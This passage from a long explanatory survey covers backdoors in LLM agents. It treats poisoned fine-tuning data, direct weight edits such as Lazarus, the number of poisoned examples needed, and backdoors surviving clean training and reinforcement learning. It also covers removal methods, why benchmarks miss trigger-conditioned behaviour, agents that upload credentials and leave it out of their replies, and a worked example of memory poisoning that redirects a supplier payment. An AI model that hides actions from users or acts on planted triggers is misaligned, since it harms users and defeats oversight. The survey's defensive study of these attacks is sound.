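In the WebArena version, the poisoned examples had to pass more checks. Following an existing data-collection method, the researchers sent out hundreds of agents with different personalities to explore, all running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After every four steps, another agent wrote down what goal the exploration seemed to serve. A third agent scored whether the trajectory made sense for that goal, and the researchers kept only the high-scoring trajectories. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples ended up in a dataset of 54,000. The researchers also tried four guardrail models as a further filter, and even the most sensitive one would have missed more than 370 of the poisoned examples.

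After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time on tau-Bench and about 92 percent of the time on WebArena. The student models' task success also rose, from 23 to 44 percent on tau-Bench and from under 1 to 16 percent on WebArena, so a developer who compared the model before and after would have concluded that the new data helped.

The trigger in these tests was the injected text itself, so the students might have been responding to ordinary prompt injection rather than a backdoor. To check, Boisvert and colleagues showed the same text to the student models before fine-tuning. The models followed it 17 percent of the time on tau-Bench and 41 percent on WebArena. Much of the effect therefore came from the poisoned training, which turned a temporary attack on the teacher into a lasting weakness in the student.

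This check leaves some doubt about what the students learned. They responded to an explicit instruction, which a clean model sometimes obeys too, rather than a harmless cue such as a brand name or a date. They may therefore have become more obedient to injected text instead of learning a separate trigger. Boisvert and colleagues formally define the trigger and the instruction as different pieces of text, but their experiment doesn't show that the trigger would work alone. This matters for defense because a filter at deployment is more likely to catch an instruction to leak data than an innocent phrase.

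The baseline of 41 percent may also be too low. It comes from a model that could complete fewer than 1 in 100 web tasks, so it may sometimes fail to follow an injected instruction because it lacks the ability. A student fine-tuned on clean trajectories would be a fairer comparison. On tau-Bench, though, the gap between 17 and 100 percent is too large for a low baseline to explain much of it.

The attack also depends on the teacher following the injected instructions. The Llama teacher dates from 2024, and a developer whose teacher resists injections better would collect fewer poisoned trajectories. But the injections don't have to succeed often, since poisoning 5 percent of the examples was enough on tau-Bench and 2.3 percent was enough on WebArena.

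### Control of the fine-tuning itself

An attacker who has already poisoned the data or the base model can leave the fine-tuning to an honest developer, whose training run plants the backdoor or carries it over from the base model. Other attackers fine-tune the model themselves. They choose all the data and the training method, and then only have to get someone to use the model.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 that putting a backdoor in a model can take little effort. Digital Trends reports that she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to use different JavaScript coding conventions, even when a user told it not to. She then trained it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost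 less than 100 dollars.

Her model writes insecure code that someone else runs, so it isn't strictly a backdoor in an agent. The report also gives no success rate and doesn't describe a trigger. Always writing flawed code is easier for a model to learn, and easier to detect, than writing it only under a chosen condition.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the backdoor that uploads a user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year, and did so much more systematically. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack succeeded in at least 90 percent of triggered cases. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and runs commonly reached it only from about 1,000.

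### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

These experiments give thresholds that differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Experiment | What the model learned to do | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton-Fear | Write code with a security flaw | 10 | Worked "reliably"; no rate given |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tau-Bench | Leak a customer's details | 40 | 0% |
| | | 80 | 1% |
| | | 100 | 97% |
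| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | Leak the user's goal | 225 | Lowest number with any success |
| | | 454 | 99% |
| Souly and colleagues | Write gibberish | About 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials alongside the correct tool call | Fewer than 750 | No run reached 90% |
| | | About 1,000 or more | Runs often reached 90% |

The numbers in the table are not directly comparable. An "example" is a whole document in the pretraining experiment, a multi-turn conversation in Pallakonda and colleagues' data, and a single step on a web page in the WebArena data. The standard of success also varies. The figure of 225 is where an effect first appeared, whereas no run below 750 passed a demanding test. Pallakonda and colleagues would have found a much lower threshold if they had counted any success at all.

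Their model also had a harder task to learn. Each poisoned conversation differed from a clean one only in the year and the added upload, so the model had to learn that the year alone determined whether to add the upload. It also had to make this malicious call without dropping the legitimate one. They trained only a small set of added weights, while Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model.

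The size of the model probably matters as well. With 200 poisoned examples on tau-Bench, the attack succeeded 47 percent of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99 percent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Paxton-Fear likewise found larger models easier to compromise. The threshold of 750 comes from a model near the bottom of this range, so it may be lower for the models that companies actually deploy. (Size doesn't always help the attacker. Syros and colleagues had more success with the smaller of their two coding models.)

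Despite these differences, all of the thresholds are small compared with the datasets that developers use and with what a language model can write on request. Pallakonda and colleagues had one generate about 9,000 conversations for their experiment.

### Why the count matters more than the share

Most evidence suggests that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant a backdoor, so a developer cannot count on protecting a model by collecting more clean data. This contradicts the common belief that enough clean data will dilute the poison.

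In the pretraining experiment, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The same 250 documents made up a far smaller share of the largest model's training data but still planted the backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned examples to a clean set of fixed size, so the count and the share of poisoned examples rose together on each benchmark, and their effects can't be separated within a single benchmark. At a poisoned share of 1 percent, the attack failed completely on tau-Bench, with 40 poisoned examples, but almost always worked on WebArena, with 454. This only suggests that the count matters, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

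Pallakonda and colleagues give the best evidence for fine-tuned agents, because they varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data separately. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, the backdoor didn't install even when those examples made up almost half of the data. The researchers found no steady trend when they grouped their runs by poisoned share.

A likely explanation is that most clean examples never show the trigger, so the model can't learn from them how to behave when it appears. Adding more of these examples leaves the backdoor in place. Clean data should weaken a backdoor if it shows the trigger followed by good behaviour. This seems to have happened in Yang and colleagues' shopping experiments when the trigger covered many kinds of clothing. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily write such examples on purpose.

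The share of poisoned examples in the training data affects whether a backdoor stays hidden. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor ran the payload on at most 2 percent of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit, and the backdoors in the rest would soon have been noticed. The clean conversations have earlier dates, so they teach the model to upload credentials only in the chosen year. With too few of them, it learns to upload credentials whenever it can.

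Adding clean examples to a suspicious dataset will not remove a backdoor if the dataset contains enough poisoned examples. It may even help the attacker by making the model behave better when the trigger is absent.

Near the lower threshold, an attacker's success also depends on chance. Pallakonda and colleagues repeated some training runs with the same data and changed only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. In one set of four runs, the attack success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent, although the training loss (the usual measure of how well a model has fitted its data) was almost identical. This variation is a reason not to read much into an exact threshold, such as the jump between 80 and 100 examples on tau-Bench. An attacker who controls the training can reduce this problem by testing each model and publishing one that works.

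### Modified copies

Zeng and colleagues point out that people who run an open-weight model often download a version that somebody has compressed to fit cheaper hardware, fine-tuned for a particular job or merged with another model. People also share adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a known model behaves. A deployer who has the genuine base model can still run a backdoor if the adapter contains one.

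At this step the attacker needs an account on a site where people share models, and a reason for others to choose their copy. A good benchmark score is often reason enough. The attacker doesn't control the victim's prompts, software or monitoring, and didn't need to in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment.

The choice of original model offers little protection. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes altering five open-weight models with different architectures so that they inserted malicious code when they worked on particular software projects. He calls this alarmingly simple and reliable, whatever the model's design or origin. (He published the demonstration on the site of a security company, which has an interest in the threat.)

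The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* disputes that this is a problem with open weights. It argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), so anyone who insists on the original release and checks its hash is unaffected. It adds that customers who rent a model over the internet are worse off, because the provider can replace the weights without telling them.

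The objection is right about people who can use the original model. But many deployers want a modified copy because it does something the original doesn't. For them, a fingerprint only confirms that they received the file the publisher uploaded, which helps if they trust that publisher. A fingerprint also doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the original release.

### Editing the weights directly

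The attacks described so far all rely on training the model on examples. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft show that an attacker with access to a model's weights can instead plant a backdoor by changing a tiny number of them, using a method they call Lazarus.

A language model contains many thousands of units called neurons, each of which responds to certain patterns in the input and influences the model's next word. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them hardly changes the model's output. Lazarus rewrites the weights of a few dormant neurons so that they stay inactive on normal inputs. When the trigger appears, they activate one after another, and each forces the model to write one token of the payload. The number of edited neurons therefore depends on the payload's length, but the payload can be short because a short command can download and run a program of any size.

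Press reports give a higher number of neurons than the paper does. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports ten, and TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration with ten in a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper reports seven neurons for that model, six for a model with 27 billion parameters, and fewer than ten in general. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the paper's main tests used a short, harmless payload, and a longer command would need more neurons.

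In the demonstration, the agent was repairing a web server and worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which programmers see often, and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an external script.

Microsoft describes the method as needing no model training, but this is true only of its basic version. The main results come from a refined version that briefly trains only the edited weights. With 23 example trajectories, 7 of which contained the trigger, the 8-billion-parameter model produced the payload in at least 98.8 percent of triggered test cases. The larger model reached 51 percent with the same number of examples and 84 percent with about 2,400. Neither model produced the payload in any test case without the trigger.

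The edits did little visible damage. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, the original 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference of four could be due to chance.

These success rates measure how often a model predicted the payload when given a recorded trajectory. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tests in which triggered models act freely would help to show whether the results hold for complete attacks. The researchers also tried to make one edit work across several kinds of agent with different action formats. It succeeded 75 and 26 percent of the time in two formats they had used to fit it, and 40 percent of the time in a format they had not. An attacker who doesn't know which software the victim uses would therefore have a much lower success rate than the headline figures.

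Lazarus mainly changes who can plant a backdoor, and has less effect on what the backdoor can do. Even if a developer checks every trajectory and trains the model carefully, someone can still alter the finished file. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways in, and an employee with permission to change the weights wouldn't need to break in. Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed too, although such a concentrated edit is easier to find if they have kept a copy of the original weights to compare the file with.

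The attack may not take much expertise either. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. According to the paper, the agent discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026. The researchers then spent months developing and testing it.

### Use by real attackers

Researchers planted all of the backdoors described above. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence".

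The closest thing to a public case also came from researchers. Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model to state one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks, which showed that an altered model could be publicly available and seem normal. However, this model only answered questions, and the company made it to demonstrate a risk.

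Attackers do upload another kind of malicious model file, which uses a format that can contain program code and runs that code as soon as someone loads the model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Rapid7, another security company, has analysed files that use this method to fetch further programs and disguise their communication with the attacker. People sometimes call such files backdoored models, but the harm comes from the added code and doesn't depend on the weights. A file format that can't contain code prevents this attack, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, because that backdoor consists only of numbers.

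The 400 files show that attackers already use model-sharing sites and that people download what they find there. They are weak evidence of how common weight backdoors are. A scanner can recognise malicious code in a file, but a backdoored model is designed to behave normally until its trigger appears. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary malware. Attackers may also have had little reason to use weight backdoors so far, because malicious code in a model file runs immediately on the victim's machine, while a weight backdoor works only once someone gives the model tools, credentials and the right trigger.

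## Why a backdoor survives further training and stays out of sight

In experiments on agents, backdoors have survived ordinary fine-tuning, testing and use. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually fine-tunes it for its own work, which might overwrite a backdoor. It then tests the model, which might trigger the backdoor, and releases it to users, who might notice the agent doing something they never asked for. Researchers have recently found kinds of training that remove many backdoors.

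### Fine-tuning on clean data

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built language models that wrote harmful text when a cue such as the stated year appeared in the prompt, and then put those models through safety training. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training could even backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it stopped reacting to the near misses trainers had found but still reacted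 to the real trigger.

Huang and colleagues note that Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that a poisoned language model could keep its backdoor after fine-tuning for a new task. *Sleeper Agents* later showed that safety training could also fail to remove a backdoor.

Those models only produced text. The main evidence on agents comes from Boisvert and colleagues, who fine-tuned their backdoored base models on clean data. For tau-Bench, they planted a backdoor through retail tasks, then fine-tuned the model on 70 clean airline examples and between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use. The attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on airline tasks. For WebArena, they made the test more favorable to the defender by fine-tuning on the same web trajectories used to create the backdoored model, with every poisoned example removed. The attack then succeeded 100 percent of the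 time. The clean training improved the agents' task performance at first but did not remove the backdoor.

As with clean examples added to a poisoned dataset, none of this training data contained the trigger, so none of it trained the model to keep or drop its response to the trigger. That response can still change by accident, because the weights behind a backdoor may also affect other behavior.

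These were hard cases for the defender, though, because half of the tau-Bench model's original training data and a quarter of the WebArena model's had been poisoned. In another test, the researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on retail tasks with different shares of poisoned data, then triggered them on airline tasks, which were not in the training data. Models trained with 50 percent and 5 percent poisoned data both leaked data almost every time on retail tasks, but on airline tasks the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time with the first and 82 percent with the second. Heavier poisoning made the backdoor carry over better to unfamiliar tasks, and it may also make the backdoor harder to remove.

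The clean training for tau-Bench was also gentler than the training that planted the backdoor, with fewer passes over the data and smaller changes to the weights at each step. Huang and colleagues cite a second case, in which Wang and colleagues' agents kept their backdoors after fine-tuning on trustworthy data. But Wang and colleagues had poisoned half of their training data too. So there is strong evidence that backdoors persist in heavily poisoned agents, but little evidence for lightly poisoned ones.

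More forceful training might remove a backdoor, but it can ruin the model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested clean fine-tuning on models that take both images and text. In one test, five of six attacks still succeeded more than 83 percent of the time after fine-tuning. In another, fine-tuning cut the success of one attack to 0.2 percent, but the model's score on ordinary inputs fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

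### Reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, developers often let an agent practise on tasks and reward it for the ones it completes. Boisvert and colleagues tried this on a tau-Bench model trained on data that was only 5 percent poisoned. The agent practised on 200 clean retail tasks, earning a reward of 1 for each task it completed and 0 for each it failed. Its task success rate rose from 35.4 to 44.6 percent after one pass through the tasks and stayed at about 45 percent after two more. The attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7 percent before the training to 99.6 percent at the end.

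Their training method, group relative policy optimization, has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that task. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

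Suppose the trigger appears during training, and in half of the attempts the agent sends a customer's details to the attacker before finishing the job. An attempt that finishes the job receives a reward of 1 with or without the leak. If the leak doesn't affect the agent's chances of finishing, the leaking attempts have the same $A_i$ on average as the others, so training doesn't tend to remove the leak. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that training may even reinforce it. This could happen because training credits every action in a successful attempt, including the malicious call.

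Further training is more likely to remove a backdoor if its payload interferes with the task. For example, the researchers tested a payload that sent the agent to the attacker's website. Attempts in which the agent ignored the trigger would have earned more reward on average, so reinforcement learning would have tended to weaken that backdoor.

But this requires the trigger to appear in the practice tasks, and it never did in the researchers' experiment. The agent had no occasion to leak anything, so even a reward that penalised leaks would have had no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the backdoor's survival was due to the reward and how much to the missing trigger. Boisvert and colleagues propose that future work reward each step of a trajectory instead of only the outcome. That would deal with payloads that let the task finish, but only if the developer's practice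 tasks happened to contain the trigger.

### Removal when the trigger is known

Someone who knows the trigger can weaken a backdoor by adding the trigger to ordinary requests, pairing those requests with good answers, and fine-tuning the model on them. This can take very little data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. After locating a trigger, the researchers used it to retrain the models on 512 clean prompts. The success rate of one attack fell to 0 on two of its tasks.

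*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents a way to remove backdoors without any training. As a language model processes text, each layer adds its output to a list of numbers called activations, which later layers take as input. The difference between the average activations for triggered and ordinary responses gives a direction $b$, which captures most of the backdoor's effect inside the model. Kim and colleagues edit the weights so that the layers can no longer add anything along $b$.

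Simply deleting this direction makes the model less safe, because it overlaps with the directions that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers therefore take $u$, the part of $b$ at right angles to four such refusal directions, and replace the weights $W$ of a layer's output with:

$$W^* = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying both sides by $b^\top$ gives $b^\top W^* = 0$, because $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$. The edited weights therefore write nothing along the backdoor's direction. The edit only changes what the layer writes along $u$, which has no component in the refusal directions, so what the layer writes in those directions stays the same. (Edits to early layers still disturb the later ones a little, and a further correction deals with that.)

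The method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, and it cut the rate to 0 percent for attacks that make a model insert malicious code into its answers. They did not test agents, but the same edit could in principle work on an agent's model. However, somebody has to find the trigger first, which is the harder part. Kim and colleagues note that several existing methods work without knowing the trigger, but that their success varies between models and attacks.

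### Removal when the trigger is unknown

Huang and colleagues tested a way around this problem on agents that use tools. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this training also removes the attacker's backdoor.

The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model that handled simulated banking, office work and everyday errands. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, particular languages and a formal style of writing. The payloads included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files. Before any defence, the attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, and the model almost never carried out the payload without its trigger.

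Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's payload, or the original backdoor survived in part or in full. The researchers then trained away the defender's backdoor in one of two ways. When they taught the model to ignore the defender's trigger and continue the task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs. When they taught it to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action, the rate fell below 5 percent in 14 of 18 runs. Teaching the model to ignore the trigger lowered task success by about 4 percentage points.

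This is much better than clean fine-tuning, probably because the two backdoors share some of the weights that turn a trigger into an unusual action. Training against one would then also weaken the other. The results fit this explanation, since planting the defender's backdoor never left the original attack intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. But a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't deliberately choose one of the same type.

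The experiment may also have made the defender's job easier than it would be in practice. Each planted backdoor taught the model to write a phrase acknowledging the trigger and to carry out the payload, which let the researchers measure recognition separately from action. The attacker's and the defender's backdoors therefore had the same structure. A real attacker would leave out the phrase and might use a completely different method from the defender's.

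Attackers can also plant several backdoors in one model. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, adding a new defensive backdoor erased only about 36 percent of the originals, but training the new one away still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. *Lethe* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning has limited success in removing backdoors with several triggers. Huang and colleagues also report that Cui and colleagues (2026) have studied backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning by making the changes that plant them resemble those of ordinary training.

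Even after a backdoor is successfully removed, traces of it may remain inside the model. Huang and colleagues estimated which words each layer was making more likely. After the removal, the model responded normally to the original trigger, but words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers. It is unclear whether later training could revive the backdoor from these traces.

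Backdoors in other components of an agent can also survive further training. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) examined a backdoored retriever, the part of a search system that picks documents for an agent to read. The researchers fine-tuned it on 27,500 clean examples, in some runs after deleting 30 percent of its weights. On two sets of questions, the system still scored 23 to 30 points lower with the trigger than without it.

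All of these researchers could check whether their removal had worked, because they had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger. A deployer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate before or after removal. Planting and removing a defensive backdoor may be a sensible precaution for a model of doubtful origin, particularly if it lowers task success by only a few points. But the deployer would see the same normal behaviour whether the treatment had worked, failed, or been unnecessary.

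### What benchmark scores show

Deployers who can't remove a backdoor might still hope to find it by testing the model before they use it. Pallakonda and colleagues checked whether benchmarks could expose their date-triggered backdoor by running 18 of them on the original models, on models fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and poisoned conversations, and on models fine-tuned on the clean conversations alone. The clean-trained models served as a control, since fine-tuning can change scores even without poison.

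Four of the benchmarks measure safety or factual accuracy. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common falsehoods, XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure social bias. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Benchmark | Original model | Clean training | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
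| TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| XSTest | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| BBQ | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

The overall average changed by a tenth of a point after poisoned training. Two other versions of the backdoored model, which also went through reinforcement learning, averaged 56.1 and 55.6, also within one point of the original.

On TruthfulQA, the backdoored model scored more than 11 points below the original, but clean training caused practically the same drop. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter model lost about 6 points on the overall average after poisoned training and about 7 after clean training. A deployer who has only the original model for comparison therefore can't tell whether a lower score is a harmless side effect of fine-tuning or a sign of poisoning.

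BBQ is the only safety benchmark with a sizeable gap, with the larger backdoored model scoring 7.7 points below its clean counterpart. The two further versions of that backdoored model scored similarly low, but both started from the same poisoned model, so they aren't independent evidence. On the smaller model the gap was only 1.6 points. Pallakonda and colleagues trained just one clean model of each size and say they can't separate the gap from chance variation between training runs. Other large gaps favoured the backdoored model. On one programming benchmark, for example, the smaller backdoored model scored 30.0 and its clean-trained counterpart 11.1.

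### Why averages miss conditional behaviour

A benchmark score is an average over many test cases. If a share $q$ of the cases contains the trigger, the score is:

$$S = (1-q)\,s_0 + q\,s_1$$

where $s_0$ is the model's average score on cases without the trigger and $s_1$ its average on cases with it. If one case in a thousand contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the agent fails every triggered case. Differences between ordinary training runs are much larger than that.

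If no test case contains the trigger, $q$ is zero and the score depends only on $s_0$. Adding test cases helps only if the trigger sometimes occurs in ordinary use. If it occurs in one case in a thousand, 3,000 randomly chosen cases have about a 95 percent chance of including it at least once.

The trigger can also be missing from a test because the test setting lacks something the deployed agent will have. Syros and colleagues tested a backdoor that depended on one of Claude Code's tools, and it never succeeded when they ran the model without that tool. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026), Haryati and Zychlinski used the presence of a shell tool, which runs commands on a computer, as the trigger, so testers who only chat with the model see nothing wrong.

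A test that includes the trigger may still miss the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents usually make the correct tool call as well as the malicious one, so a benchmark that checks only whether the requested work got done would usually give them full marks on triggered cases. Then $s_1$ roughly equals $s_0$, and the score stays about the same whatever the value of $q$. To reveal the backdoor, a test has to include the trigger and also penalise actions that nobody asked for.

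Pallakonda and colleagues argue for tests that vary everything that might change in deployment, including the date and the available tools, and that probe further wherever the model's behaviour begins to shift. They consider the design of such tests an open problem. A tester can easily try several years, but a trigger could also be a region, a customer account or a topic, and there are soon too many combinations to test.

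### What the user sees

When the trigger appears while the agent is working, the payload runs, and a user might notice it. Pallakonda and colleagues designed their backdoor to keep users from noticing.

The researchers made each poisoned conversation in their training data by copying a clean one and changing the year in the system message (the standing instructions the model reads before the user's request). They also added an upload and a made-up result showing that it had succeeded. They left everything after that result unchanged, so the assistant's reply to the user was the same in both versions and described only the work the user had asked for.

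They then tested two sizes of model, each in three versions, on 1,000 triggered requests that were not in the training data. Every version uploaded the credentials in at least 99.6 percent of cases. None of the replies mentioned the upload at the standard randomness setting, and fewer than 0.4 percent did when the researchers made the models' choice of words much more random.

When the models made the malicious call, they also made the legitimate one in 95 to 97 percent of cases, so the user still gets the requested work on time. In the other 3 to 5 percent, the legitimate call was missing, which is easier to notice.

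The unmodified model usually disclosed the same upload, so the backdoored models had learned from the replies in their training data not to mention it. In the versions that went through reinforcement learning, the researchers halved one part of the reward if the reply revealed the call, but this penalty wasn't needed because the models already never revealed it after fine-tuning. An attacker can therefore get concealment with almost no extra work by adding a malicious action to an ordinary conversation and leaving the rest unchanged.

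The researchers counted a reply as revealing if it contained identifying text from the malicious command, and they checked those replies by hand. A vaguer admission, such as a remark about having backed up some settings, could have been missed. They also tested only one payload, one trigger and two small models from the same family, so the results don't show whether a model trained this way would also conceal other harmful actions.

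### The agent's own report as evidence

How much a user can learn from a closing message that doesn't mention an upload depends on how likely the agent is to mention one. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $U$ mean that the agent uploaded the user's credentials, and let $M$ mean that its message doesn't mention an upload. Then:

$$\frac{P(U \mid M)}{P(\text{not } U \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid U)}{P(M \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

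The last fraction is the odds of an upload before the user reads the message, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The middle fraction is the factor by which the message changes those odds. Its denominator is close to 1 because an agent that hasn't uploaded anything will almost never mention an upload.

When the unmodified model uploads data, it tells the user more than nine times in ten. If the user thought there was a 1 percent chance of an upload, a message from this model that doesn't mention one lowers that chance to about 0.1 percent. The backdoored model almost never discloses the upload, so the same message from it leaves the chance at about 1 percent.

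When the user doesn't know which kind of model they have, the top of the fraction depends on each kind's share of unwanted uploads, rather than its share of all models. This is because the top covers only cases in which an upload took place. Most models are probably clean, but a clean agent very rarely uploads credentials without being asked. Suppose backdoored agents are responsible for nine out of ten unwanted uploads. The chance that an upload goes unmentioned is then about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1, or 91 percent. A silent message therefore lowers the odds of an upload by less than a tenth, even if nearly all agents are honest.

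The agent's report is better evidence about accidents. An agent without a backdoor that deletes the wrong branch of a project while trying to help will often say so, because it hasn't been trained to leave out such mistakes. A report that mentions an upload is also worth taking seriously, whatever kind of model wrote it, but a report that mentions no problems is weak evidence that there were none.

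Checking the agent's report for accuracy isn't enough to reveal a backdoor. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, the agent usually did the work it described, so a user could check every statement in its message and find them all true. The message was misleading only because of what it left out. A second model that read only the message would have the same problem. Asking the agent whether it did anything else is also a weak check, because the answer would come from the same weights.

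The upload does appear in the trajectory, because the model can only cause it by writing a tool call for the software to execute. If the software keeps a log that the agent has no permission to alter, the log will contain that call regardless of the closing message. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a monitor has to check an agent's actions rather than its replies.

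## Backdoors planted in memory, documents, tools and skills

An agent can carry a dormant harmful behaviour even if nobody has tampered with its weights. The model also acts on text that the surrounding software stores and later shows it, such as a note from last week's work, a company document, a tool description or the instructions in an installed skill. An attacker who can insert a few sentences into any of these needs no access to the training data or the weights, and a deployer who examines the model will find nothing wrong with it.

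### How planted text comes back

In *BackdoorAgent*, a test framework from 2026, Feng, Li and colleagues write this reuse of text as a formula. They split each step $t$ of the agent loop into planning, memory and tool use:

$$p_t = P(q, x_t, s_t), \qquad m_t = M(q, x_t, s_t, p_t), \qquad o_t = T(q, x_t, s_t, p_t, m_t)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $x_t$ is the context, and $s_t$ is the internal state, meaning records that the software keeps outside the context. The planning function $P$ produces a plan $p_t$, the memory function $M$ fetches stored text $m_t$, and the tool function $T$ carries out an action and returns the observation $o_t$. The software then prepares the next step:

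$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}, \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{UpdateState}(s_t;\, p_t, m_t, o_t)$$

The sign $\cup$ means "together with". Whatever the agent plans, retrieves or observes at one step is therefore part of what the model reads at the next, and UpdateState may also save some of it. An attacker who alters just one of the three outputs, once, can influence all three functions at every later step. (The rule never removes anything from the context. Real agents often shorten theirs, so planted text may drop out during a long task.)

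This rule covers a single task. Text survives from one task to the next only if the software saves it, and *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memories, has formulas for that part. In slightly simpler notation:

$$S_j = U(S_{j-1}, h_j), \qquad c_j = R(S_{j-1}, q_j)$$

The trajectory of session $j$ is $h_j$, and $S_j$ is the memory store after the session ends. $U$ is the software's procedure for saving memories, which may include summarising them or merging them with old ones. At the start of session $j$, $R$ searches the previous session's store, $S_{j-1}$, and selects text $c_j$ that seems relevant to the new request $q_j$.

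Suppose an agent handles a small firm's invoices. It summarises a delivery note to which an attacker has added a line about a timber supplier's new bank account. The summary is accurate and the user sees nothing odd. But the delivery note is part of the trajectory $h_1$, so when the session ends, $U$ saves a memory that the supplier has a new account.

Nobody mentions the supplier for the next forty sessions, so $R$ does not retrieve the entry and the agent behaves exactly as a clean one would. Then the user asks it to pay the timber bill. $R$ selects the entry, the software adds it to the context, and the model plans a payment to the account number in the entry, which is the attacker's. The payment tool reports success. When the session ends, $U$ saves another memory, which records that the agent successfully paid the supplier at the new account. If the firm later finds and deletes the first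 entry, the second can still lead the agent to send next month's payment to the attacker.

The trigger in this example is a request to pay one particular supplier, and the payload is a transfer to the wrong account. The model has done nothing unusual, since the memory is meant for looking up suppliers' details.

### AgentPoison and easier ways into the store

Chen, Xiang and colleagues gave an early demonstration of a poisoned store in *AgentPoison* (NeurIPS 2024). They attacked agents that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents or past cases and adds the closest matches to the model's context. The search usually converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the entries whose lists are nearest to the request's. The model can then follow the retrieved cases as examples.

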